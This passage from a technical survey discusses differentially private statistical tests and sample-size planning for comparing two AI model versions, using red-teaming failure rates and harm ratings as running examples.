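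On its own, the arctangent makes the problem with zeros worse. The reference variance assumes that all 2,000 prompts contribute almost equally, so z in the running example falls to 0.9. Setting q to 0.9 removes exactly the ranks that the ties occupy, which brings z back to about 2.8 at ε = 1. The evaluator must choose q without looking at the private data, but a wrong guess only reduces power. With q at 0.8 or 0.95, z is about 2. As long as the software breaks ties in size at random, the false-positive rate stays at or below its target for any q. Guessing q is therefore safer than guessing the discordance rate in the pass/fail test, where a wrong guess can raise the false-positive rate.

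Awan and Wang propose another private test for paired data, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The statistic is the largest gap, across all possible sizes of change, between the share of pairs that improved by at least that much and the share that worsened by at least that much. Replacing one pair changes this gap by at most 2/n. They also tested a variant that uses the Kuiper statistic. In simulations with a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, much closer to a typical model comparison, both new tests beat the private Wilcoxon test in every setting except normal differences with ε = 1, where Wilcoxon was best. The other settings included ε = 0.1 and differences with extreme outliers. Both new tests assume that scores never tie, however, so they too would be overcautious if 90% of the differences were zero.

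### Testing the average

The usual test of an average difference is the paired t-test, which divides the average by its estimated standard error. This ratio has no finite sensitivity even if the ratings are bounded, because one changed record can move it by any amount when the standard error is close to zero. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (Couch, Kazan and colleagues, 2019) instead releases a noisy average and a noisy variance, using half the privacy budget for each, and calculates t from the two. If the noisy variance is negative, the test reports no difference. Simulation again provides the null distribution.

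This only works for scores with known limits. Couch and colleagues rescale all differences to lie between −1 and 1, which gives the average a sensitivity of 2/n and the variance a sensitivity of at most 5/(n − 1). Harm ratings from 0 to 10 have natural limits, so each difference lies between −10 and 10. Response times and costs don't, so the evaluator must set limits in advance. Narrow limits reduce the noise but can hide severe failures. If the evaluator limits differences in harm ratings to between −5 and 5, an answer that worsens from 0 to 10 counts no more than one that worsens from 0 to 5.

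The preprint's theorem gives the average a sensitivity of 2/n, but its algorithm adds noise for a sensitivity of 1/n. An evaluator who followed the algorithm with a privacy budget of 1 would use 1.5. Anyone who reuses the test should check the published version and the code, and use 2/n.

In the same simulated setting as before, the private Wilcoxon test needed only 8% as many pairs as the private t-test, although the t-test is slightly better on normal data without privacy. Part of the reason is that the rescaled data leave much of their range unused, while ranks spread evenly over theirs. The data have a standard deviation of about 0.3, but the t-test's noise must hide a change almost seven times that large. The noise added to the variance is an even bigger problem. With 32 pairs and ε = 1, it has a scale of 0.32, but the variance is only about 0.09, so the noisy variance would be negative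 more than a third of the time.

The 8% figure doesn't carry over to large evaluations. Suppose the harm rating falls by an average of 0.12 points on 2,000 prompts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The ordinary t is about 2.7. At ε = 1, the noise on the average has a scale of 0.02 points, which reduces t to about 2.3. The noise on the variance has a scale of 0.5, compared with a true variance of 4. The evaluator would need about 30% more prompts to bring t back to 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the noise on the average has a scale of 0.2 points, which is larger than the improvement, so the test is useless.

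### Converting any test into a private one

An evaluator may prefer a test that has no private version. *The Test of Tests* describes a conversion that works for any test:

1. Split the data at random into m groups of equal size.
2. Run the ordinary test on each group, with a cut-off that gives a false-positive rate of α₀.
3. Count the groups with a significant result, and add Tulap noise to the count.
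4. Use the optimal private test for one count to check whether the rate of significant results is higher than α₀.

Replacing one record affects only one group, so it changes the count by at most 1, even if the ordinary test has unlimited sensitivity. The test in each group should be a one-sided test for improvement, because a count of two-sided results doesn't show which model did better.

The simplest way to keep the power of the ordinary test is to give each group as much data as that test would need alone. For 80% power at ε = 1, five groups are enough, so the private test needs five times the data. For 95% power it needs six times. At ε = 0.1 the factors rise to 44 and 52. (The paper's text gives these figures for ε = 0.01, but its table gives 0.1, and a rough calculation agrees with the table.) In the running example, the ordinary test has 81% power with 2,000 prompts, so this method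 would need about 10,000 prompts at ε = 1 and 88,000 at ε = 0.1.

These factors are upper limits, and adjusting m and α₀ lowers them. In one example with a large effect, the data required fell from 5 times to 3.5 times as much at ε = 1, and from 44 times to 21 times as much at ε = 0.1. The best settings usually had many small groups and a high α₀, because many weak tests were better than a few reliable ones. In the extreme case, every group has one prompt and α₀ is one half. The method is then the same as the coin-toss sign test, since each group's result is whichever model did better, with a coin toss to break ties.

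Peña and Barrientos (2022), in *Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with the Subsampled and Aggregated Randomized Response Mechanism*, also split the data, but they use an odd number of groups, randomly reverse some of the verdicts, and publish only the majority verdict. Reversing verdicts is based on randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 in which people sometimes answer a sensitive question falsely so that no single answer can incriminate them. With just one group at ε = 1, the verdict would have to be reversed 27% of the time, so the false-positive rate could never fall below 27%. A majority vote among seven groups can bring it down to 5%. At ε = 0.1 the vote needs at least 67 groups.

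A majority vote also needs each group's test to detect the difference more than half the time. If the evaluator splits the running example into seven groups, McNemar's test at the usual 5% level has only about 19% power in each, so most of the tests would miss a real improvement. The evaluator can make each group's test less strict, but only as far as the overall false-positive rate allows.

*The Test of Tests* proves that its method always has more power than Peña and Barrientos' method. The two methods treat the groups' verdicts the same way until the last step, where *The Test of Tests* uses the optimal private test. For a t-test with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at ε = 1, it needed 200 records for 80% power, while Peña and Barrientos' method needed 280. Peña and Barrientos defend publishing only a verdict by arguing that a p-value tempts researchers to adjust their cut-off afterwards.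 An evaluator can publish the p-value and still avoid that temptation by announcing the cut-off in advance.

Specialised tests usually need less data than these conversions. In one comparison of three groups, the specialised private test by Couch and colleagues needed 22% less data than the test of tests. Levine and Ramsay found that the test of tests performed better than their own specialised tests for differences in spread with 100 records and ε = 0.5, but generally worse with more records or a larger ε.

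### Shuffling the models' scores

A permutation test creates its null distribution from the data. For a paired comparison, it swaps the two models' scores on a random half or so of the prompts, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. If the models are equally good, the real average difference should look like one of the shuffled ones.

A permutation test can be made private by adding noise to the real statistic and every shuffled one. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2023) shows that noise with a scale of twice the sensitivity divided by ε is enough, however many shuffles there are. Dividing the privacy budget among the statistics would leave each with at most a twentieth of it, because a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles. The factor of two arises because the result depends only on whether the real statistic exceeds a cut-off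 calculated from all the statistics, so the noise has to hide only those two numbers. Adding the same kind of noise to every statistic keeps the real one comparable with the shuffled ones, so the false-positive rate is correct for any sample size. It stays correct even if the evaluator has miscalculated the sensitivity, although the privacy guarantee then fails.

Kim and Schrab proved their results for shuffling records between two separate samples and for testing whether two variables are related. Their argument extends to swapping scores within pairs, because the swaps don't depend on the data and the sensitivity is the same after any set of swaps. This extension is a new derivation, and it requires the models' scores to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than equal averages.

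This test handles zero differences correctly because swapping two equal scores changes nothing. The shuffled statistics therefore have the right variance without the evaluator estimating the discordance rate. On the running example, the equivalent z is about 2.6 at ε = 1, slightly below the 2.8 from releasing the difference and the total. For the harm ratings above, it is about 2.3, the same as for the private t-test, but without the risk of a useless variance estimate. At ε = 0.1, the doubled noise greatly weakens the test, and z on the running example is only 0.7.

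The privacy proof covers only the verdict at a cut-off fixed beforehand, not publishing the p-value as well or trying several cut-offs. Kim and Schrab criticise methods that split the data into groups because they usually lose power and nobody knows the best number of groups in general. But those methods can produce a private p-value, as the test of tests does.

### One average per person

When each person counts as one record, their average difference is a graded score even if every answer only passes or fails. These averages also tie much less often. If each red-teamer's 20 prompts are independent, only about 30% of red-teamers would have an average of exactly zero, a share that caused no problems for Couch and colleagues' test.

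The table compares several methods that protect everything a red-teamer wrote. The figures are newly derived, and those for the mean assume that the evaluator already knows the sampling variance.

| Method | z at ε = 1 | z at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with averages between −1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mean, with averages limited to −0.25 to 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Private sign test, one win or loss per person | 2.0 | 0.7 |
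| Private Wilcoxon test | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Without privacy, z would be 2.8. The Wilcoxon test does well at ε = 1, where W would be about 1,500 against a two-sided cut-off of 1,271. It does well because ranks are spread across a known range, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess suitable limits for the averages. The sign test is also a version of the test of tests, with one group per person and α₀ set to one half. It needs less noise and does best of these methods at ε = 0.1, as Levine and Ramsay's results suggest, but with only 100 people none of them could reliably detect the improvement at that ε.

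## Does comparing prompt by prompt still help once noise is added?

Nearly all the tests so far subtract one model's score from the other's on the same prompt. This requires both models' answers to every prompt, which an evaluator can't always get. Live users, for example, usually talk to only one version. Comparing two separate groups instead is less precise, and the size of the loss depends partly on the privacy noise.

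### Why shared difficulty helps

Miller gives two formulas for the variance of the difference between two models' average scores on n prompts. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the variance is

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B))/n,

where s_A and s_B are the models' scores on a single prompt. With pairing it is

(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B))/n,

where x_A and x_B are the scores that the models would average on a prompt if they answered it many times. The covariance is positive when the prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

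In the running example, the variance per prompt is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 for the old model and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 for the new one, or 0.196 in total. If the models' failures were unrelated, both would fail on 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of prompts. Both actually fail on 6%, so the covariance is 0.048, and subtracting it twice leaves a variance of 0.100. Pairing therefore lowers the standard error from 0.99 to 0.71 percentage points and raises z from 2.02 to 2.83. The unpaired formula includes variation from one model getting harder prompts than the other, which can't happen here because both models answered the same ones.

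Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of pairing across more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models of similar ability, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's scores, or about half the variance without pairing. The running example fits this rule, although its counts are invented. Pairing helped less on multiple-choice tests where the models did little better than guess, because lucky guesses by one model are unrelated to lucky guesses by the other. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for tests of harmful answers. If a model's failures were purely random and equally likely on every prompt, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the sampling error.

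### Pairing also saves privacy noise

The noisy difference b − c has a noise variance of 8/ε². If the evaluator instead publishes a noisy failure count for each model on the same prompts, each count needs noise with a scale of 2/ε, because replacing one prompt can change both counts by 1. When a reader subtracts one count from the other, the two noise variances add up to 16/ε². The reader also can't tell how often both models fail on the same prompt, so they have to use the unpaired formula.

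An evaluator who wants to publish both failure rates can avoid the extra noise by releasing the sum and difference of the two failure counts, as with the discordant counts. The noise variance of the difference stays at 8/ε². A reader can recover each failure count by adding or subtracting the two released values and halving the result. Each recovered count has a noise variance of 4/ε², half of what it would have if the evaluator had released the two failure counts directly.

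If the two models answer different prompts, each prompt affects only one failure count. A noise scale of 1/ε is then enough for each count, and the difference in counts has a noise variance of 4/ε². But with the same total number of prompts, each model answers only half of them, which doubles the effect of any noise on its failure rate. The table compares the designs, assuming failure rates of 12% and 10%. The first row also assumes that the evaluator knows the discordance rate. These figures are new derivations.

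| Design | Total prompts | z without privacy | z at ε = 1 | z at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy difference, same prompts | 2,000 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 1.26 |
| Two noisy failure counts, same prompts | 2,000 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 different prompts for each model | 2,000 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 different prompts for each model | 4,000 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.42 |

With 2,000 prompts, pairing doubles z compared with splitting the prompts between the models, both without privacy noise and at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, it raises z by only about 50%. As ε shrinks further, the advantage approaches a factor of √2 (about 1.41). Sampling error becomes negligible next to the privacy noise, so cancelling out differences in prompt difficulty no longer helps, but pairing still needs less privacy noise than splitting.

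The last row, where ε = 0.1, is an exception. Giving each model its own 2,000 prompts works better there than running both on the same 2,000, with 4,000 answers either way. Below an ε of about 0.14, spreading the noise over more prompts helps more than controlling for prompt difficulty. This exception matters only if answers are expensive and private prompts are plentiful, as they might be for long agent tasks drawn from user logs. Running both models on all 4,000 prompts is better still if the evaluator can afford it, and gives a z of 2.3 at ε = 0.1.

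### Several answers to each prompt

Averaging K answers to each prompt reduces the variance from randomness in the answers by a factor of K. In an example by Miller, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question give a model's average score a third less variance than one answer does, and four give it half as much. More answers can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

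The evaluator can average any number of answers to each prompt without adding more privacy noise, because a prompt's average difference stays between −1 and 1, so replacing that prompt still changes the total difference by at most 2.

Collecting more answers to each prompt reduces the sampling variance, but it is hardly worth the money once privacy noise dominates. Suppose that two-thirds of the variance in the running example comes from randomness in the answers. Four answers from each model to each prompt would halve the variance. If the improvement stayed at 2 points, z would rise from 2.8 to 4.0 without privacy, and from 2.8 to 3.9 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it would rise only from 1.26 to 1.33, because the privacy noise variance of 800 is already four times the sampling variance of 200.

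Two-thirds may be too low, because Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from randomness in the answers was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 coding questions, Wang estimates that a gap must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and between 2 and 4 points when pairing is combined with averaging.

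Averages are graded scores, so the number of discordant prompts no longer gives the variance. The evaluator can instead release noisy sums of the differences and of their squares. Replacing one prompt changes these two sums by at most 2.25 in total, up from 2, so the noise scale grows by only an eighth. This derivation is also new.

Miller advises against the alternative of lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which averaging can't remove. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions.

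Averaging also changes what counts as a better model. Wang imagines two models that answer each question correctly 60% and 61% of the time. With enough answers, the gap becomes statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. In red-teaming, the bigger problem is that attackers can retry. A model that fails every prompt 10% of the time has a lower average failure rate than one that always fails 20% of the prompts and never fails the rest. But an attacker with 50 attempts at any given prompt would almost certainly get a harmful answer from the first model. To measure this risk, the evaluator can count a prompt as a failure if any of its 50 answers is harmful, which again leaves the sensitivity unchanged.

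Collecting more answers to each prompt doesn't replace adding more prompts either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard whose published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separated four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models. None of the pairs remained distinguishable once the reanalysis allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models.

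An evaluator can also average the verdicts of several AI judges without adding privacy noise, but researchers disagree about how much judges matter. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety data, three sources of error involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. But Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested model, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

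These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Messing measured the uncertainty in average scores, while Kaplan used the same judge to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If a judge is equally strict with both versions, pairing cancels the effect of that strictness on the difference between them. Pairing can't correct a judge that prefers one model's style, and Messing's analysis doesn't measure that preference, so averaging over several judges remains a sensible precaution.

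### Replayed conversations

Pairing requires the old model's score on each prompt, not just its total. Kaplan notes that companies update models without changing their names, so the old version may no longer be available. An evaluator who has kept its answers, or at least its score on each prompt, can still run a paired comparison.

Conversations are harder to pair than single prompts because a user's second message responds to the model's first reply. *TactiNavi* (2026), which tests changes to an AI coach for game players, handles this by keeping the earlier replies as recorded and regenerating only the reply under test. A change is eligible for release only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its improvement is above zero and it passes several other checks. *Tokengeist* (2026) instead copies the user's messages from the record and regenerates every reply.

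Either method gives two scores per conversation, so an evaluator can use the private paired tests. But neither shows how the conversation would have gone with the new model. Suppose the old model guessed what a vague request meant, but the new model asks the user. The user's recorded second message won't answer that question. Such mismatches were common in *Tokengeist*. For 16% to 20% of the replies, every candidate was of the wrong type, such as an action where the recorded reply had asked the user for missing information. The model then received an extra instruction to produce the recorded type of reply.

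Earlier replies can make a large difference to later ones. Li, Li and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replacing all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and regenerating the last one. Across 2,973 conversations, the final score rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect was concentrated in some conversations. Li and colleagues picked 237 in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. Some of that improvement is due to chance, since each conversation had several tries, but in a check on one model, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation.

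Li and colleagues note that their results exclude any effect of users adapting to different replies. A comparison based on replay has the same limit. It estimates which model responds better to a fixed series of user messages, but a company deciding whether to launch a model also wants to know which model's conversations go better. The two questions are the same for the first message of a conversation.

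Agents that use software tools raise a similar problem. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a task with the recorded tool outputs from running it again on live systems. Recorded outputs keep the comparison fair but don't cover actions the old agent never took. Running the task live avoids this gap, though the systems may have changed since the first run.

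The choice of conversations can also bias a replay. Suppose a filter picks out conversations in which the old model gave a harmful reply, and the evaluator compares those replies with the new model's replies to the same prompts. If both models fail such prompts half the time, the old model's measured failure rate will be 100% and the new model's 50%. The evaluator should regenerate the old model's replies too, so that neither model is scored on replies the filter selected for being harmful.

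### When each user sees one version

To learn how real conversations go, a company can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Suppose it assigns 1,000 users to each version and records whether each user receives any harmful answers. At the failure rates in the running example, 120 users of the old version and 100 users of the new one would receive at least one.

Under Fisher's sharp null hypothesis, the same 220 users would have received a harmful answer from either version. The p-value of Fisher's randomisation test is the share of possible random assignments that put at least 120 of them in the old version's group. It is about 0.09, or 0.17 for a two-sided test, so the result isn't significant. With 2,000 paired prompts, the same failure rates gave a p-value of 0.005.

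In *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes*, Qingyang Sun and Jerome Reiter develop private versions of this test, treating each user's group as public and the outcome as private. They first considered adding noise to the p-value itself, but its sensitivity is at least one half. If no user receives a harmful answer, the one-sided p-value is 1. If a single user of the old version receives one, the p-value falls to 0.5, because half of all random assignments would have put that user in the same group. At ε = 1, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of at least 0.7, while the p-value can only lie between 0 and 1. Adding users doesn't reduce the noise, because the sensitivity stays the same.

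Their preferred method is Bayesian denoising:

1. Add whole-number Laplace noise to the failure count in each group. Each user belongs to only one group, so one changed outcome affects only one count, and both counts can use the full ε.
2. List every possible pair of true counts. Weight each pair by how plausible it was beforehand (by default, all pairs are equally plausible) and by how likely the noise was to turn it into the published counts.
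3. Calculate Fisher's p-value for each pair.
4. Report the weighted distribution of these p-values, which shows what the confidential p-value probably was.

Only the first step uses the private data, and the rest is post-processing.

Sun and Reiter simulated 1,000 noisy releases for each of twelve datasets. With 500 people in each group and success rates of 60% and 50%, the p-value from the confidential data was 0.0009. The 95% intervals for this p-value had an average width of 0.002 at ε = 1 and 0.058 at ε = 0.2. With success rates of 55% and 50%, the p-value was 0.064, and the average widths were 0.065 and 0.42. With only 50 people in each group, the intervals at ε = 0.2 covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Every real difference they simulated was larger than the 2-point difference in the running example.

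An evaluator can use the distribution to reject the null hypothesis when the confidential p-value was probably below 0.05. This rule is meant to match the result that the private data would have given, but limiting false positives requires a stricter rule. In a medical example with about 15,000 patients, a 5% false-positive rate at ε = 0.2 required that probability to be above 95% or 99%, depending on the calibration method. Sun and Reiter also developed a test that uses the noisy counts directly and found that it had similar power, so an evaluator who needs only a test result can skip the Bayesian steps.

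The medical example was ADAPTABLE, a trial that compared two daily doses of aspirin. On the higher dose, 569 of 7,536 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 590 of 7,540 on the lower dose (p = 0.75). The private method correctly reported no significant difference at ε = 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At ε = 0.06, it estimated a 49% probability of a significant result and gave no verdict. A second noisy release with an additional ε of 0.07 was enough to produce a verdict, bringing the total to 0.13. Because the trial found no difference between the doses, it is a weak test of whether the method can detect a real one.

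A company could restore some of the pairing by giving each user both versions for a week each, in random order. Sun and Reiter suggest that matched pairs would need less noise because the null distribution of the sign test depends only on the number of discordant pairs. But this number is confidential too, so the tie problem returns. Users may also carry habits from the first week into the second. Random order balances this effect between the versions but doesn't remove it.

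Friedberg and Rogers (2022), in *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups*, studied private A/B tests at LinkedIn that check whether a new feature widens or narrows the gap between groups such as races or genders. Most earlier work on private A/B tests protected users' outcomes and treated their groups as public, as Sun and Reiter do. In Friedberg and Rogers's setting, the company already knows the outcomes, and the sensitive fact is which group a user belongs to. A user's race stays the same across experiments, so releasing even noisy results from hundreds of tests a day would soon use up any reasonable privacy budget. They instead randomise each user's group label once and reuse the randomised label in every test.

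## How many prompts or users are needed?

An evaluator must choose the number of prompts before knowing how the models compare. Without privacy noise, the 2,000 prompts in the running example give 81% power. With it, similar power requires between 1.04 and about 40 times as many prompts, depending on the privacy budget and on how many prompts each person may supply.

### The formula

Suppose the evaluator releases only the difference b − c from n prompts, with Laplace noise added. Let d be the true difference between the models' failure rates and r the discordance rate. Before noise is added, b − c has mean nd and a variance of about rn from the random choice of prompts. If each user may supply up to k prompts, the sensitivity is 2k, and the noise adds a variance of 8k²/ε².

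For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average has to lie 2.80 standard deviations from zero. It takes 1.96 to reach the cut-off and another 0.84 to put 80% of the results beyond it. With z = 2.80, this means

n²d² = z²(rn + 8k²/ε²).

The solution of this quadratic equation is

n = (n₀/2) × (1 + √(1 + 32k²d²/(z²r²ε²))), where n₀ = z²r/d².

Without privacy the evaluator needs n₀ prompts, and everything after n₀ in the formula is the cost of privacy. The table gives the results for an improvement of 2 percentage points and a discordance rate of 10%, as in the running example:

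| Design | Prompts needed | Multiple of n₀ |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,960 | 1 |
| ε = 1, each prompt is a record | 2,040 | 1.04 |
| ε = 0.1, each prompt is a record | 5,060 | 2.6 |
| ε = 1, up to 20 prompts per user | 8,960 | 4.6 |
| ε = 0.1, up to 20 prompts per user | 80,200 | 41 |
| ε = 1, a coin toss for each tie | 19,600 | 10 |

Coin tosses are so expensive because they make every prompt count as discordant, which raises r to 1.

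These figures are new derivations based on reasoning from earlier work. Vu and Slavkovic (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Clinical Trial Data*, derived rules for adjusting the sample size of private tests on yes-or-no outcomes. Mulay, Lane and Hennes (2022), in *Private Hypothesis Testing for Social Sciences*, extended the approach to Gaussian noise. They add the same two variances, but their final formula multiplies z by the total variance instead of its square root. With the noise in the running example at ε = 1, that formula would require 2.9 times as many prompts as without privacy, when 1.04 times as many are enough.

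The usual Gaussian noise that Mulay and colleagues assume, with a δ of one in 100,000, would raise the requirement at ε = 1 from 2,040 prompts to about 2,650.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the discordance rate. Miller suggests estimating such quantities from earlier evaluations, but if those used the same private prompts, the estimate uses some of the privacy budget. An estimate from public prompts uses none of it but may give the wrong rate. If the true rate is 15% instead of 10%, the evaluator needs 2,990 prompts at ε = 1. An evaluator who tests the difference using a cautious upper limit on the discordance rate, calculated from the noisy total, needs about 2,400.

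The formula also treats Laplace noise as normal. Laplace noise has heavier tails, which move the correct cut-off further from zero, but it is close to zero more often, so fewer real improvements miss the cut-off. At the 5% level and 80% power, these effects nearly cancel. With 5,060 prompts at ε = 0.1, the cut-off for the noisy difference rises from 70.8 to 72.5, and power is still about 81%. The tails matter more at stricter significance levels. If the privacy noise is much larger than the sampling error, a test at the 1% level needs about 14% more prompts than the formula gives.

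Finally, the formula assumes that one user's prompts are unrelated. With 20 prompts per user and the earlier example's correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 1,960 to about 5,700 prompts without privacy, and from 8,960 to about 11,300 at ε = 1. The relative increase is smaller with privacy because most of the uncertainty then comes from the added noise, which the correlation doesn't affect.

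### When privacy noise dominates

The sampling variance of b − c grows with the number of prompts, while the variance of the privacy noise stays the same. The two are equal when

n = 8k²/(ε²r).

If each prompt is a record and r is 10%, privacy noise is the main source of error in datasets with fewer than 80 prompts for ε = 1, or fewer than 8,000 for ε = 0.1. With up to 20 prompts per user, the threshold for ε = 1 rises to 32,000 prompts.

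Halving the difference an evaluator wants to detect quadruples the number of prompts needed when sampling error dominates, but only doubles it when privacy noise dominates. This is because, with n prompts, the privacy noise in the average difference shrinks as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. Privacy therefore increases the required number of prompts by a smaller factor when the difference is small. At ε = 0.1, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2.6 times as many prompts as it would without privacy, while detecting a 1-point improvement takes 1.6 times as many (12,800 instead of 7,840).

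A central question for Chen and colleagues is how large a sample must be before privacy noise becomes negligible. They prove that it eventually does, in a limit where the sample grows while the difference to be detected shrinks. The formula above behaves the same way if r stays fixed while d shrinks, but an evaluator with 2,000 prompts and ε = 0.1 is far from that limit.

An evaluator who already has a dataset can use the formula in reverse to find the strongest privacy that still leaves enough power. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) calls this kind of approach "utility-first" and notes that it is rarer than fixing the privacy budget first. For a 2-point improvement, 2,000 prompts allow an ε as low as 1.4, 3,000 allow 0.22, and 5,000 allow 0.10. Adding the first thousand prompts is especially worthwhile because it cuts ε by a factor of about six. The evaluator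 must base the calculation on planned values of d and r, because choosing ε from the private results would reveal something about them.

### Counting people instead of prompts

If a record is everything one person contributed, the number of people matters more than the number of prompts. Asking each person for more prompts reduces the sampling error, but it also raises the sensitivity in proportion to the number of prompts, so the privacy noise in the average difference doesn't shrink. However many prompts each person writes, the evaluator needs at least z√8/(dε) people. For a 2-point improvement, that is 396 people at ε = 1 and 3,960 at ε = 0.1.

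At ε = 1, the evaluator could recruit 2,040 people who write one prompt each, 640 who write five, or 450 who write 20. The red team of 100 in the running example is too small in every case. With a team that size and noise scaled to the full possible range, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 8 points or more.

If the evaluator limits each person's average difference to between −0.25 and 0.25, about 160 people with 20 prompts each are enough, which reduces the total from 8,960 prompts to 3,200. But if prompts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, these limits would clip the averages of about 4% of people.

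### Rare failures

The most dangerous failures are usually much rarer than 12%. If a new version reduces the rate of some failure from 0.5% to 0.3%, that is a 40% reduction, but d is only 0.2 percentage points. The discordance rate could be as high as 0.8% if the two versions never fail on the same prompt. It is 0.3% if half of the old version's failures recur in the new one, as in the running example.

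| Design | Prompts if r = 0.3% | Prompts if r = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 5,900 | 15,700 |
| ε = 1, each prompt is a record | 7,900 | 16,600 |
| ε = 0.1, each prompt is a record | 42,600 | 48,200 |
| ε = 1, up to 20 prompts per user | 82,200 | 87,400 |

At a discordance rate of 0.3%, privacy at ε = 1 adds 34% to the number of prompts needed, compared with 4% in the running example. The comparison depends on very few prompts, since only about 18 of 5,900 would be discordant, split roughly 15 to 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 is noticeable next to a difference of 12, and at ε = 0.1 the standard deviation rises to 28. Breaking ties by coin toss would require about two million prompts.

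The 2,000 prompts in the running example would be too few to answer this question even without differential privacy. They would contain about six discordant prompts, and a split of five to one has a p-value of 0.22.

The normal approximation is unreliable with so few discordant prompts, so the evaluator should check the planned sample size by simulation. *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* suggests doing this for experiments with separate groups.

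Using harder prompts is the most effective way to reduce the number needed. Suppose red-teamers write prompts on which the old model fails 12% of the time, and the new version again reduces failures by 40%, to 7.2%. If the new version still fails on half of the prompts the old model failed on, the evaluator needs only about 330 prompts at ε = 1 and 1,800 at ε = 0.1. The result then describes the models' behaviour under attack, and failures in ordinary use may not have fallen by the same proportion.

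### Typical evaluation sizes

A team that keeps its prompts secret may not even publish how many it has, so public benchmarks are the easiest comparison. The table lists the smallest improvement, in percentage points, that a test could detect with 80% power at various dataset sizes. It assumes a discordance rate of 10% and unrelated prompts. A dash means the improvement would have to exceed 10 points, which is impossible at that discordance rate. Terminal-Bench tests agents on computer tasks, HumanEval tests coding, MGSM and MATH test mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The last row uses the size of METR's study of Claude Code conversations.

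| Dataset | Size | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1, 20 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 9.4 | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 | 8.4 | – | – |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| METR's study | 250,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A private set the size of HumanEval is barely useful even without noise, and adding much noise makes it useless. A few thousand prompts work well if each prompt is a record and ε is 1. Protecting everything a user contributed takes far more data. Companies with large numbers of conversations have enough, but red teams usually don't.

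Counting each language version as a separate question can also overstate the size of a benchmark. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages. If a private evaluation had that structure and treated all ten versions of a question as one record, the smallest detectable improvement at ε = 1 would be 3.6 points instead of 1.8, even if the ten scores were unrelated.

The existing planning tools for AI evaluations leave privacy out. Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons:

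n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

The two z terms add up to 2.80 for the usual error rates, and δ is the difference to be detected (d above). The variance ω² comes from real differences between the models across questions. The σ² terms come from randomness in each model's answers, and averaging over K answers reduces them. With one answer per question, the bracket with the variances is essentially r.

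In Miller's main example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when ω² is 1/9 and the answers aren't random. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. Adding the privacy noise raises the number needed to about 1,040 at ε = 1, so this advice still roughly holds. At ε = 0.1 the number rises to about 3,170, so 1,000 questions are too few.

Another of Miller's examples has only 198 questions, and the answers vary a lot when a question is repeated. Asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With privacy noise, it would fall from 13.9 to 8.6 points at ε = 1, but only from 42 to 41 points at ε = 0.1.

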